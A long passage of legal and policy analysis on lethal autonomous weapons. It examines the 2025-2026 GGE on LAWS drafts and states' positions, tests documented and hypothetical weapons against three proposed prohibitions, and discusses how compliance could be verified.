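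So neither property implies the other, but the two are related. Each additional task or setting that a weapon can reach gives people more to foresee, and a weapon that learns may reach settings that nobody has listed. An investigator who knows only that a drone can widen its own target class therefore has good reason to suspect that nobody could anticipate its effects. Surprising effects alone are very weak evidence that a drone can change its task, since poor detectors and passers-by are much more common explanations.

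### Ban it, treat it as a warning, or regulate it

The best argument for an outright ban is about responsibility. The law on attacks applies to the people who plan, decide on and carry them out. If a commander orders a strike on tanks and the weapon adds fuel lorries to its targets, nobody has planned or decided on the strikes against the lorries. According to the UN transcript of the September session, a delegation that supported keeping the concept of human control made the related argument that such control is necessary for determining who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon's operations lead to a violation.

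A ban would also be easier to apply than the rule on effects. Before anyone has chosen a battlefield, a reviewer could examine the design to see whether the software can enlarge its own limits without a person's approval. The answer would be the same whether the weapon was used over a desert or a town. This would help treaty parties check on one another, though inspectors would need access to software that armies are very unlikely to share. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye specified that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

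A ban on all task-changing would forbid some changes that protect civilians. A drone that can abandon a lorry parked beside a school and go after an approved target in open country has changed its task, and it is preferable to one that can't. The ban would also stop a group of drones from extending its search area from one empty stretch of ocean into another, though it is hard to see whom that would protect.

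Treating the ability to change tasks as evidence of unpredictability avoids those results. A state wanting to use such a weapon would have to show that people could anticipate and limit its effects across every task it could switch to. The sea drones would pass this test, but the swarm over the town would not. This approach needs no new prohibition, because paragraph 2 of the December draft already contains the test. But it leaves out the argument about responsibility. For example, a drone might add fuel lorries to its targets in a place where every lorry happens to be military. Its effects may be acceptable even though no person decided to attack lorries.

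The drafts took the mildest course: they recommended that states prevent material changes and let them decide how. This was probably all that 128 parties could accept. The recommendation also applies to every autonomous weapon, whereas a ban would apply only to those that fail its test. Its weakness is that states face no consequence for ignoring it.

The right treatment seems to depend on what the weapon can change. A ban is justified for weapons that can add to the classes of thing they attack, because distinction begins with somebody deciding what kinds of thing are targets, and a separate program that could enforce limits on area or time can't reliably enforce that decision. For weapons that can extend their own area or duration, it would be enough to presume that their effects are unpredictable unless a state shows that there are no civilians within reach. Regulation is enough for weapons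 that switch between a few tasks that people have examined. Weapons that set their own goals are dangerous mostly because a new goal could take them past their limits. If the limits on targets, area and time really are locked, the main risk is that the weapon won't do what its commander wanted.

People who think machines should never select whom to kill will find this too permissive, and no set of limits will satisfy them. Their objection applies equally to weapons whose task never changes.

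### Whether a person's approval in advance is enough

Armies that want flexible weapons can answer most of these concerns by saying that a person authorised everything before launch. Türkiye made a version of this argument on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it understands paragraph 36(d) as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being", including functions for self-protection and navigation. No delegation replied when the chair invited further comments, so nobody recorded a different reading at that meeting, though this doesn't mean the other delegations agreed.

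The statement is correct but limited. A weapon that acts within its parameters has not modified them, so the drone that switches from radars to launchers in the valley complies with the rule if its commander approved both tasks.

If permission to change the parameters can itself be a parameter, a commander could tick a box marked "may extend area as required", and every later extension would fall within what a person had authorised. On that reading the rule would prohibit nothing, because somebody always switches the weapon on. A 2025 remark by In den Bosch, that taking a device out of its box is probably not an intervention, counts against this reading. For the rule to prohibit anything, a person must approve the new limits, not just the weapon's freedom to choose them.

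Of Türkiye's two examples, navigation is mostly harmless, since a drone that flies around a storm attacks nothing new. The other, self-protection, can mean dodging a missile, but it can also mean firing at whatever launched it. A naval drone might be assigned to hunt warships and also permitted to defend itself against any craft that approaches at speed. If a rescue boat races towards it, the drone may fire on a vessel that no one would have put on its target list. A drone also has no crew to save, so the usual reason for giving soldiers wide latitude to defend themselves does not apply.

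Supporters of prior approval can point out that armies have long given orders of this kind. Bomber crews in the Second World War had secondary targets in case cloud covered the first, and often had permission to attack targets of opportunity. On 1 April 1944, American crews who had lost their way mistook Schaffhausen, in neutral Switzerland, for a German town and bombed it, killing about 40 people. Permission in advance is an ordinary part of war, but it was risky even when planners could rely on the judgement of a crew who could look down and reconsider. A drone has no one aboard to make that judgement.

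Approvals can go out of date. A planner might examine a second target area at six in the morning, and the drone might switch to it at eleven, after a market has opened there. Brazil told the expert group in 2025 that the control needed varies with the system, the environment and the mission, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, no single time limit on approvals would suit every case.

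Fresh approval is not always better, however. If one operator supervises forty drones and each sends a request for a change every ten minutes, the operator has fifteen seconds for each request and will probably start agreeing to most of them. The December draft calls on states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A planner who spent an hour the night before with maps and recent photographs may have exercised more judgement than an operator who pressed "approve" at the moment of attack, but under the December wording the operator's click would still count as human intervention.

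Advance approval seems to cover a later task only if the person who gave it could have ordered that task as a separate mission, knowing what they knew at the time, and if those facts still hold when the weapon switches tasks. Approving both tasks in advance is then no different from giving two orders. If the person could not have described the later task, or the weapon cannot detect that the facts have changed, the approval covers only the original mission.

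A weapon that reaches the edge of its approved area without a radio link should then keep its existing limits and either stop or return to base. An enemy who knows this rule can exploit it by jamming the link and driving the launcher out of the area. Commanders can reduce this risk by approving a larger area at the start, as long as they have examined all of it.

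## Five weapons judged against the three categories

The three proposed bans apply to different things. The first prohibits an act, making civilians the object of an attack, so the evidence is what someone was aiming at on a particular occasion. The second prohibits a type of weapon, so a finding that a weapon is inherently indiscriminate would hold wherever any army used it. The third concerns effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, which depend on both the weapon and its surroundings, so a finding about the same weapon can change quickly when the surroundings change.

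A lawyer can therefore judge a weapon from its specifications alone only under the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and even then must make assumptions about its normal use. To apply either of the other rules, the lawyer needs to know the mission. Arguments about autonomous weapons often skip this step. The German research institute GIGA (2026) argues that systems deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments, which it says breaches Articles 48 and 51 of Additional Protocol I. If this is right, it is a strong case against using those systems in cities, but it would not show that they are indiscriminate by nature or that any commander was aiming at civilians.

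Realistic missions are now easier to find. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes 43 invented military situations on land, at sea and in the air. Twenty-nine come from a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, and 14 from Alpha's later fight against an armed group. The compendium appears to be the work that UNIDIR (2026) first announced as a "field manual". Each scenario sets out a mission, its targets and one or more ways to use autonomous weapons. It also varies facts such as civilian presence and sensor performance, with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version of each. According to UNODA, UNIDIR scheduled four workshops on the scenarios during the final Geneva session.

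UNIDIR's compendium contains no legal conclusions or real weapons. It is well suited to the rule on effects, because changing one variable at a time shows which fact the answer depends on. It is less useful for the ban on indiscriminate weapons, since a reviewer would have to assess the same weapon in every setting where the army expects to use it. The verdicts below apply the wording of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft to two documented weapons and three that are wholly or partly hypothetical, using the compendium's settings where they fit.

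### Harpy, a drone that homes on radar

Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy drone since the 1990s. Before launch, its operators load a search area and the types of radar signal to look for. The drone then circles for hours, and when its seeker detects a matching signal, it dives on the source and explodes. Nobody has to approve the strike. The original model has no camera, so it cannot detect people standing beside the radar. The Harop, a later related drone, adds a camera and a link to an operator.

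Using the Harpy against air-defence radars along a front line would break none of the three bans. Its users aim at military equipment, and few civilian transmitters produce the signals of a missile battery's radar, so users can reliably direct the drone at military objectives. If the area around the radars is empty, they can also anticipate and limit the harm.

One of UNIDIR's scenarios sets a similar task in a much harder environment. A small mobile missile system operates from residential blocks in Beta Prime, a crowded city, and has disrupted Alpha's flights. It transmits briefly, moves between narrow streets and imitates civilian communications. In the adverse version, rooftop antennas and broadcasting equipment use overlapping frequencies, and civilians live and work next to the target.

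A Harpy would fail the rule on effects there. Alpha's commander might be able to estimate the harm in one street well, but the radar could next transmit from another, beside a bus stop or a clinic. The enemy could also choose where the drone strikes by leaving a cheap decoy transmitter in a playground. The Harpy would pass if Alpha knew that civilians had left the entire search area, or if it could confine the search to an airfield outside the city.

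The ban on targeting civilians would apply if somebody deliberately added the signal of a civilian airport's approach radar to the drone's library and the airport had no military use. The attack would be on a civilian object even if the runway was empty.

### Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. In automatic mode it searches for, tracks and fires at objects whose speed and course mark them as threats. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, which leaves a sailor little time to decide whether to fire. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen.

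The gun meets the adopted characterisation of an autonomous weapon because it can identify, select and engage a target by itself. On the open sea it breaks none of the three bans, because an incoming missile is one of the clearest military objectives and rounds that miss usually fall into empty water.

The Phalanx can still hit the wrong thing, since it cannot tell friend from enemy. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The fault lay in using the gun in unsuitable circumstances, so the incident is weak evidence that the gun is indiscriminate by nature.

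The verdict could reverse in harbour. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a five-second burst contains 375 rounds, and those that miss could come down on land. For this reason, when engineers adapted the gun to protect bases on land, they replaced the solid metal naval rounds with shells that destroy themselves in the air. A crew that left the gun in automatic mode beside a busy port, under the approach path of an airport, would have trouble showing that it could limit the gun's effects.

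Even a successful interception can hurt people. In UNIDIR's scenario about drones approaching an airbase, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask about falling debris and failed interceptions over populated areas. The military advantage of saving the base may justify some of that harm, but the defender must consider the harm before switching the system to automatic.

### A drone that selects people by face or clothing

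This case is hypothetical, though parts of it exist. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small attack drone programmed to strike without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed a person by itself.

A drone that matches faces needs a list of people to target. UNIDIR's scenarios include two commanders whom Alpha wants to kill. One is a general in Beta's army, whom Alpha may lawfully attack as a combatant. The other leads fighters in the armed group and is travelling in a civilian vehicle. Attacking either commander would not by itself break the ban on targeting civilians. Listing a journalist or a mayor who takes no part in the fighting would break it, even with the same drone and software.

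Whether the drone meets the rule on effects depends mostly on how many people are nearby. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 0.1% in a farmhouse with ten strangers and about 39% in a market with 5,000. If the intelligence was wrong and the commander never came to the market, every match there would be a mistake. The drone would break the rule in the market, but might meet it in the farmhouse if its warhead was small and the user knew who else was inside.

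Face matching also exposes a gap in the 2026 elements, whose characterisation excludes a weapon when people have chosen the specific target or specific group of targets. A drone sent after one named commander arguably fits that exclusion, and so might a drone with a list of 200 named people. Many campaigners would regard the drone with the list as a leading example of a killer robot. A government could answer that the weapon only carries out a human choice, although the software still determines whether a face belongs to someone on the list.

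Clothing describes a class of people, so the exclusion would not apply to a drone that selects targets by what they wear. A drone that targets the enemy's uniform might break none of the three bans if it attacks soldiers in a trench with no civilians nearby. It would still endanger people whom the law protects, because military medics and wounded or surrendering soldiers also wear uniforms. Medics who belong to the armed forces are not civilians, so a separate rule prohibits killing them. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether a system can recognise medical personnel, and whether its training included the red crescent as well as the red cross.

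The drone does much worse under the three categories when the fighters wear no uniforms. If the profile is a dark jacket and a headscarf, and the commander knows that most men in the district dress that way, the attack targets those men. Nobody could limit its effects in a town, either. If engineers built the drone for use in such towns, it would also be indiscriminate by nature under the ICRC's test of normal or expected use.

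### A sea mine that moves and chooses its targets

The mine considered here, which patrols for weeks and picks targets as it goes, is a hypothetical example, but the US Navy has fielded separate mines that each do part of this. CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. When its sensors detected a submarine, the capsule released the torpedo to pursue it, and the system was designed to ignore surface ships. Another American mine travels under its own power from a submarine to a chosen spot, then settles on the bottom.

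In UNIDIR's closest scenario, Beta tries to close the Sigma Reaches, a narrow passage that warships and merchant ships both use. Beta can lay mines with an autonomous system, or station autonomous weapons that attack vessels entering a defined zone. In the adverse version, warships and merchant ships have similar signatures, and neutral ships keep sailing through.

The most important fact is what triggers the mine. A vessel does not become a military objective just by entering a zone Beta has drawn on a chart. If the mine attacks every large ship and Beta knows that only merchant ships are due that week, Beta is attacking civilian objects. If warships and merchant ships are both due, the more natural charge is an indiscriminate attack. A trigger limited to submarines would be far safer, because few civilians operate them, but it could still hit a civilian craft. In another UNIDIR scenario,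 an underwater contact may be a submersible maintaining a cable.

The rule on effects is harder to satisfy when a mine can move. At only one knot, a mine can travel 720 nautical miles in thirty days. If it isn't confined to a fixed area, warnings to ships about the original minefield and forecasts based on the traffic there soon become almost useless.

Of the five weapons, a roaming mine that attacks any large ship and has no boundary, timer or means of recall is the most likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because its users could not confine it to waters without civilians. With a working boundary, a reliable timer and a trigger that only warships set off, it would no longer be indiscriminate by nature, and in a closed stretch of sea it might break none of the proposed bans.

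The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines already forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether its deactivation rules apply to autonomous weapons. Read literally, the rules cover only mines that explode on contact, not a mine that recognises ships by sound. But the reason for the one-hour limit applies equally to both kinds of mine, because after an hour the location of either may be unknown.

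### A drone group that reassigns its targets

This weapon is a hypothetical group of twelve drones, ten with small warheads and two with large ones, that divide a fixed list of targets among themselves. A similar documented weapon is the American Golden Horde bombs, which chose jointly among targets that planners had approved.

UNIDIR describes a suitable hypothetical battlefield in the Sigma Mountains. Beta's troops, armoured vehicles and artillery are spread along 30 to 40 kilometres of border, among farms and hamlets, with temporary command posts beside civilian buildings. One of Alpha's options is to use an autonomous weapon that follows Beta's units as they disperse and attacks them when they are exposed.

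Suppose a planner assigns a small drone to a command post twenty metres from an occupied farmhouse. Its warhead is lethal within five metres. The enemy shoots the drone down, and the group passes the target to a drone whose warhead is lethal within thirty metres. The target is still lawful, but the lethal area is now 36 times as large and includes the farmhouse. If the planner approved only the targets, nobody has anticipated this harm, and the attack breaks the rule on effects. The attack would comply with that rule if the software allowed only small warheads near the farmhouse.

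Reassignment can also lose information. One drone may have used a thermal camera to confirm that a vehicle is a rocket launcher. If the drone that takes over has only radar, it may pick up a tractor in the next field instead. The group therefore has to pass on the evidence as well as the target's position, and the new drone has to be able to check that evidence.

The group doesn't break the ban on targeting civilians as long as its list contains only military objectives. That could change if it recognised troop concentrations by the number of people standing together, a possibility that Persi Paoli and colleagues raise. Forty people in a field might be an infantry platoon or, in farming country, workers bringing in a harvest. The group also isn't indiscriminate by nature, because an army could use the same twelve drones lawfully against an isolated artillery park.

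### The verdicts together

| Weapon and setting | Attack on civilians? | Indiscriminate by nature? | Effects people cannot anticipate and limit? | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy against radars on an empty front line (documented) | No | No | No | The radar moves among inhabited city blocks |
| Phalanx on the open sea (documented) | No | No | No | The ship is in a busy port under an airport's approach path |
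| Face-matching drone in a crowded market (hypothetical) | No, if everyone on the list is a lawful target | No | Yes | The commander is confirmed to be in an isolated house with no civilians |
| Clothing-matching drone in a town, against fighters without uniforms (hypothetical) | Yes, if the user knows that most matches will be civilians | Yes, if such towns are its normal setting | Yes | The enemy wears uniforms and no civilians are within reach |
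| Roaming mine that attacks any large ship (partly hypothetical) | Yes, if the user knows that only merchant ships are due | Yes, without a boundary, timer or recall | Yes | The mine attacks only warships, in a closed area, for a limited time |
| Drone group with mixed warheads near farms (hypothetical) | No | No | Yes | The software ties each target to a suitable warhead |

The clothing-matching drone and the roaming mine can each fall under two or all three categories. Both have target profiles so broad that a user who knows the surroundings also knows whom the weapon will hit. The rule on effects applies to the most cases because it covers both the weapon and the place where it is used.

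The uniform-matching drone over an isolated trench is the clearest example of a weapon that critics want to ban but the three categories may allow. The ICRC (2026) would prohibit it because it targets people, however accurate it is. Critics who want a person to control each attack as it happens would also object to the Harpy. The UN Secretary-General's 2023 call for a ban, which Persi Paoli and colleagues cite, might not cover either weapon. It concerns systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and both weapons have at least some plausible lawful uses.

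Several verdicts depend on facts that only the weapon's user has. If a face-matching drone kills a journalist, an outside investigator can see who died but not whether the journalist was on the target list. If the journalist was listed, somebody attacked a civilian. If not, the software made a wrong match, and the question is what the user should have expected. Outside investigators also can't see the Harpy's signal library or the drone group's rules for dividing up targets. Persi Paoli and colleagues repeatedly ask whether a system records how it identifies and prioritises targets. Such records would help a state investigate its own forces, but they would help outsiders only if the state released them.

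### Whether it matters which ban applies

The category makes little difference to the responsibility of the state that used the weapon. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it, whichever rule they broke.

The category a weapon falls into can decide whether its commander can be charged with a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes intentionally attacking civilians a war crime. It also covers inherently indiscriminate weapons, but only those that are under a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex, which states have never adopted. There is no separate crime of using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was intentionally attacking civilians or knew that the harm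 would be clearly excessive. In a case about the roaming mine, a shipping schedule showing that the commander knew civilian ships would be in the area would therefore be more useful to the prosecutor than an engineer's report on the mine.

The Arms Trade Treaty makes a similar distinction for exporters. It forbids its parties to approve a sale if they know the buyer would use the arms to attack civilians or commit certain other grave crimes. For other serious violations of humanitarian law, they must assess the risk, and have to refuse the sale only if the risk is "overriding".

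The category would have mattered more under the December draft's paragraph on manufacture and transfer. It covered weapons that nobody can use lawfully, so it would have applied to the roaming mine but not to the Harpy, even if an army had misused it in a city. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion of a later version of the paragraph, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of diversion. The chair said the matter might return in negotiations on a future instrument. If it does, a finding that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature could prohibit its manufacture, while a finding under either of the other bans would still restrict only its use.

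## Whether the prohibitions add to existing law

One objection to a ban that restricts only use is that existing law already restricts the same uses. Attacking civilians is a war crime whatever the weapon. Customary law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and Article 51 of Additional Protocol I covers weapons whose effects cannot be limited. If a government accepted all three prohibitions in the December 2025 draft, its lawyers would have trouble naming an attack that the draft newly made unlawful.

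States have also said explicitly that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the expert group agreed that states must meet their obligations under international law throughout these weapons' life cycle. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution of 1 December, reaffirmed that any weapon that people cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used". The resolution isn't binding, but states use "reaffirm" for what they regard as settled.

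Restating an existing rule can also do harm. The new wording may leave something out, as the December draft left out the exception for civilians who take part in the fighting. And a special rule for one kind of weapon may suggest that the general rule did not cover it.

### The Russian and American objections

Russia made the broadest version of this argument at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate did not see "any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, since humanitarian law already applies in full. The delegate added that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm done in war.

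These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If the bans only repeat the law, they can't prohibit a lawful weapon that spares civilians. Russia would lose something only if the bans went further than the law, or if vague wording made military lawyers cautious about approving lawful weapons.

The United States told the expert group that several paragraphs "either misstate IHL or exceed the scope" of the convention and the group's mandate, according to the United Nations transcript. A paragraph that misstates the law is not redundant, because it differs from existing law. The delegation did call the rule on effects duplicative, but it accepted the substance of the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons.

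The Americans also objected to a clause stating that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". They pointed out that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. Russia replied that the law applies to every weapon, even if how it applies varies. The American point is correct, and it weakens the argument that the prohibitions are redundant. States already had general rules on attacks when they wrote special ones for mines and incendiary weapons, so they did not treat the general rules as a sufficient reason to reject specific ones.

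### Türkiye's statement on legal effect

Türkiye joined the consensus on 4 September on the understanding that the elements do not "create new legal obligations or alter or expand" existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript. It described the text as a "technical reference" that should not affect legitimate research, development or industrial activity. The chair agreed to Türkiye's request to put the statement on record.

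One state's statement cannot change what the others accepted, and the elements were not binding on any state. Portugal, which supported the text, also told the group that it was "not codifying or developing new international law", according to the United Nations transcript.

The statement matters more for customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A court might later treat a text adopted by consensus as evidence of that belief, but the statement makes it much harder to use this text as evidence of Türkiye's belief. Türkiye is still bound by rules that are already customary, such as the ban on attacking civilians, but the statement protects it on less settled points, such as the duty to review new weapons.

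### What a specific rule can settle

Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much open, and that a specific ban can settle how they apply. For example, the convention's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, repeats the rules against attacking civilians and against indiscriminate use, then adds numerical requirements. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% of them must self-destruct within thirty days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines must also give a detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. These rules set a failure rate for armies to meet, where previously any army could claim that its mines were discriminate enough.

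None of the three prohibitions specifies an acceptable error rate. The term "inherently indiscriminate" doesn't include one, and the rule on effects depends on what humanitarian law already requires. A commander who doesn't know whether existing law allows a drone with a 5% error rate over a farming village couldn't settle the question by reading the prohibitions. Austria wants common rules because states may interpret the law differently, but a test that depends on existing law leaves any such differences in place.

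The December draft is more specific about human judgement and control, listing limits on duration, area and the number of engagements. But it only recommends these limits, and it gives no figures for them either.

The ICRC partly accepts the criticism that the prohibitions restate existing law. Its August 2026 working paper proposed additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL". One addition, a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, would clearly be new law. The ICRC and Russia therefore seem to agree that the prohibitions stay close to existing law, but Russia concludes that states don't need them, while the ICRC concludes that states need further prohibitions.

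### States outside Additional Protocol I

A treaty on autonomous weapons could also bind governments that never joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Türkiye, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside it but joined the amended protocol on mines, which contains wording close to Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. They therefore accepted, for one type of weapon, much of what they had declined to accept for weapons in general. The mines protocol also applies in civil wars, where Additional Protocol I generally does not apply and there are few treaty rules on attacks.

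Customary law already prohibits all five states, as well as armed groups, from attacking civilians, which limits the gain. The gain would be largest for the rule on effects, whose customary status is less clear.

A new protocol would also bind only the states that join it, since parties to the convention accept each protocol separately. Türkiye could let a protocol pass and never ratify it, which seems likely given its opposition to a binding instrument. To bring in reluctant governments, drafters have to offer a weaker text. The states that wanted to ban cluster munitions faced this problem in 2007 and moved their negotiations out of the convention. They got a much stronger treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

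### Acts before use

The strongest reply to the claim that the prohibitions are redundant is that a treaty could prohibit conduct that occurs before a weapon is used. Humanitarian law mostly governs conduct in war. Apart from requiring governments to review new weapons, it does little to stop them from building a weapon they could never lawfully use.

Chemical weapons show how a ban on developing and possessing a weapon can add to a ban on using it. A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and governments went on to accumulate tens of thousands of tonnes. The 1993 convention also banned their development, production and stockpiling. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying them under international supervision in 2023.

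The texts differ widely in how many of these earlier acts they cover.

| Text | Use | Design and development | Manufacture and stockpiling | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Banned |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Banned | Development banned | Banned, with an exception | Banned, with exceptions |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Banned in the three categories | States must take the rules into account | States "shall refrain" if the weapon has no lawful use | Same as for manufacture |
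| ICRC proposal on targeting people, August 2026 | Banned | Development banned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2026 elements, as adopted | Ruled out | References removed | Paragraph deleted | Paragraph deleted |

Bans that apply before use best suit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, for which a treaty could prohibit every stage from design to export. The ban on targeting civilians could apply before use only where a weapon's design reveals that purpose. The rule on effects that cannot be predicted or controlled could hardly apply before use at all.

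It is also hard to say whether a software change counts as development, manufacture or use. An army can turn a lawful drone into a prohibited one by sending it a new target profile, and can do the same to 10,000 drones in an afternoon. Under the December draft, an autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and technological components, so a company that sold only the targeting program might not be transferring one, even though the buyer could install the program on drones it already owned.

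### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

Under paragraph 4 in section III of the December draft, states were to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law. States could still retain, acquire or transfer the minimum quantity necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy the weapons afterwards.

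Observers criticised the exception at the January 2026 consultation. According to Acheson, Robert in den Bosch said it came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Critics replied that the convention bans a defined set of weapons, whereas the draft would let states keep weapons that humanitarian law already rules out. One participant wanted the paragraph removed, partly because it left out the convention's reporting duties.

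The drafters had also dropped a limit on training. The cluster munitions treaty allows training only in how to detect, clear or destroy the munitions. The December draft did not specify what the training was for, so an army could have kept prohibited drones to teach its soldiers to operate them. The exception did not cover manufacture, so a state could have acquired a real enemy drone to practise against but could not have built a copy.

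The paragraph covered only weapons with no lawful use, which are few. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, a University of Nottingham representative proposed a version that would also have covered weapons prohibited under the rule on effects. The wider version would have been difficult to apply, because a manufacturer can't know whether an army will use a drone over a desert or a town.

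The provision was paragraph 34 of the July draft, and the ICRC listed it among the prohibitions it asked states to keep. In den Bosch said the provision went through "numerous variations" before he removed it on 3 September.

He worried that replacing "shall" with "should" would weaken existing obligations. That was reasonable for transfers, which the Arms Trade Treaty already restricts for its parties, but it is less convincing for manufacture and stockpiling. Most states have no general obligation not to make or keep a weapon merely because they could not lawfully use it, so even "should" would have added something.

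Germany stated for the record that it still considered these issues an integral part of future negotiations. Cuba said that most of those present had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand thought the group could have kept its main substance in less prescriptive wording. None of the three blocked the report over it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November 2026 conference did not produce a mandate for a treaty. The group can still reconsider the paragraph when it drafts an instrument.

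### Design and development

Paragraph 8 of section III was the December draft's second provision on conduct before use. It required states to take the prohibitions and other measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. This was weaker than a ban, but it gave engineers a reason to consult a lawyer before writing a target profile.

By September the chair had moved this provision to the end of the text, as paragraph 48, to make clear that it covered everything before it. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the move. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia wanted to delete the paragraph because another one, on legal reviews, already dealt with the stages of development. The two overlapped only partly, because a legal review assesses whether an army could lawfully use a weapon, while paragraph 48 would also have applied to measures such as time limits and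 deactivation, which engineers have to build in from the start.

Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains no references to design and development. This omission matters most for measures that must be built into the weapon. For example, if engineers leave out a receiver for an abort signal, a commander can't add one just before an attack.

### What an inspector could see

Even a ban that clearly adds to the law will do little if nobody can tell who is breaking it. For autonomous weapons, the facts that determine whether there was a violation are mostly in software and orders. An investigator can measure a crashed drone's warhead and find its camera, but the crash may have destroyed the file containing the target profile, and the wreckage can't show what the commander knew about the district. Even whether the drone was autonomous may depend on one setting that controls whether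 it waits for an operator's approval before striking, and the wreckage would look the same either way.

A weapon's hardware is better evidence of what the weapon cannot do than of how it was used. If a drone has no radio receiver, fibre-optic cable or other link to an operator, nobody approved its strike after launch, but the presence of a link doesn't prove that anyone was using it. Similarly, a drifting mine with no timer or other means of shutting down will remain a hazard, but the presence of a timer doesn't prove that anyone set it.

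Regular inspections of an army's stocks would not solve the problem either, because the army could delete a prohibited target profile before the visit and reinstall it that evening. If a tenth of its 1,000 drones carried the profile, an inspector who checked thirty at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, but only if the profile was still installed during the visit.

### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

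The ban on blinding lasers depends on a weapon's purpose as well as its physical effects. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and it defines blindness partly by a measurable threshold, vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Engineers can measure a laser's power and wavelength and calculate the injury it would cause at 500 metres, but those measurements don't establish why somebody built it. The protocol exempts incidental blinding when soldiers use lasers against optical equipment, so a government could describe its weapon as a device for disabling gunsights.

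The laser ban therefore has the same difficulty to a lesser degree, and it provides for no inspections. It has still held up well, probably in part because armies had little to gain from breaking it. A soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy at the distances where such a laser would be useful. Autonomous weapons offer much larger advantages, particularly where the enemy jams radio links, so a ban on some of them might not hold up as well without inspections.

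The Convention on Cluster Munitions defines the weapons it bans mostly by their physical design. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, which an inspector can check by opening a munition and weighing the submunitions. After an attack, unexploded submunitions often remain on the ground, and investigators can use them to identify the weapon.

One exemption from the ban on cluster munitions comes much closer to autonomous weapons. It applies to munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation, and be designed to "detect and engage a single target object". The exemption covers some artillery shells that release two submunitions, which scan the ground for armoured vehicles. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions, but needs trials to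 find out whether they can distinguish a tank from a bus.

This treaty has no routine inspections either. Its parties file annual reports, and a party that doubts another's compliance can send it questions through the UN Secretary-General, which it has 28 days to answer. By the end of 2023, parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions. Observers can watch a government destroy munitions, but they have no comparable way to confirm that it has deleted a target profile, because a copy may survive on another server.

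### Proposals for checking compliance

The mildest proposal in the talks, in the December draft, required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations. Russia called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and asked the group to delete it. Pakistan replied that the mechanisms would be internal, so each state would choose its own procedure, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. On 3 September, In den Bosch cut the paragraph to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". A state that investigates itself has access to the software and the orders, but it also has an interest in clearing its own commanders.

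Outsiders could check more if armies kept records that they couldn't secretly alter. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a system for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics. It uses a standard cryptographic function to turn a file into a short code, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. An army would log what the operator saw and did in each engagement, send only the log's code to a neutral body, and keep the log secret. If that body later questioned a strike, the army would produce the log, and inspectors would check that it still matched the code.

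The code proves that nobody edited the log later, but not that the log was accurate when it was written. An army could also leave an embarrassing strike out of the log, although wreckage or satellite pictures might expose the gap. And a record that an operator pressed "approve" does not show that the operator thought about the decision.

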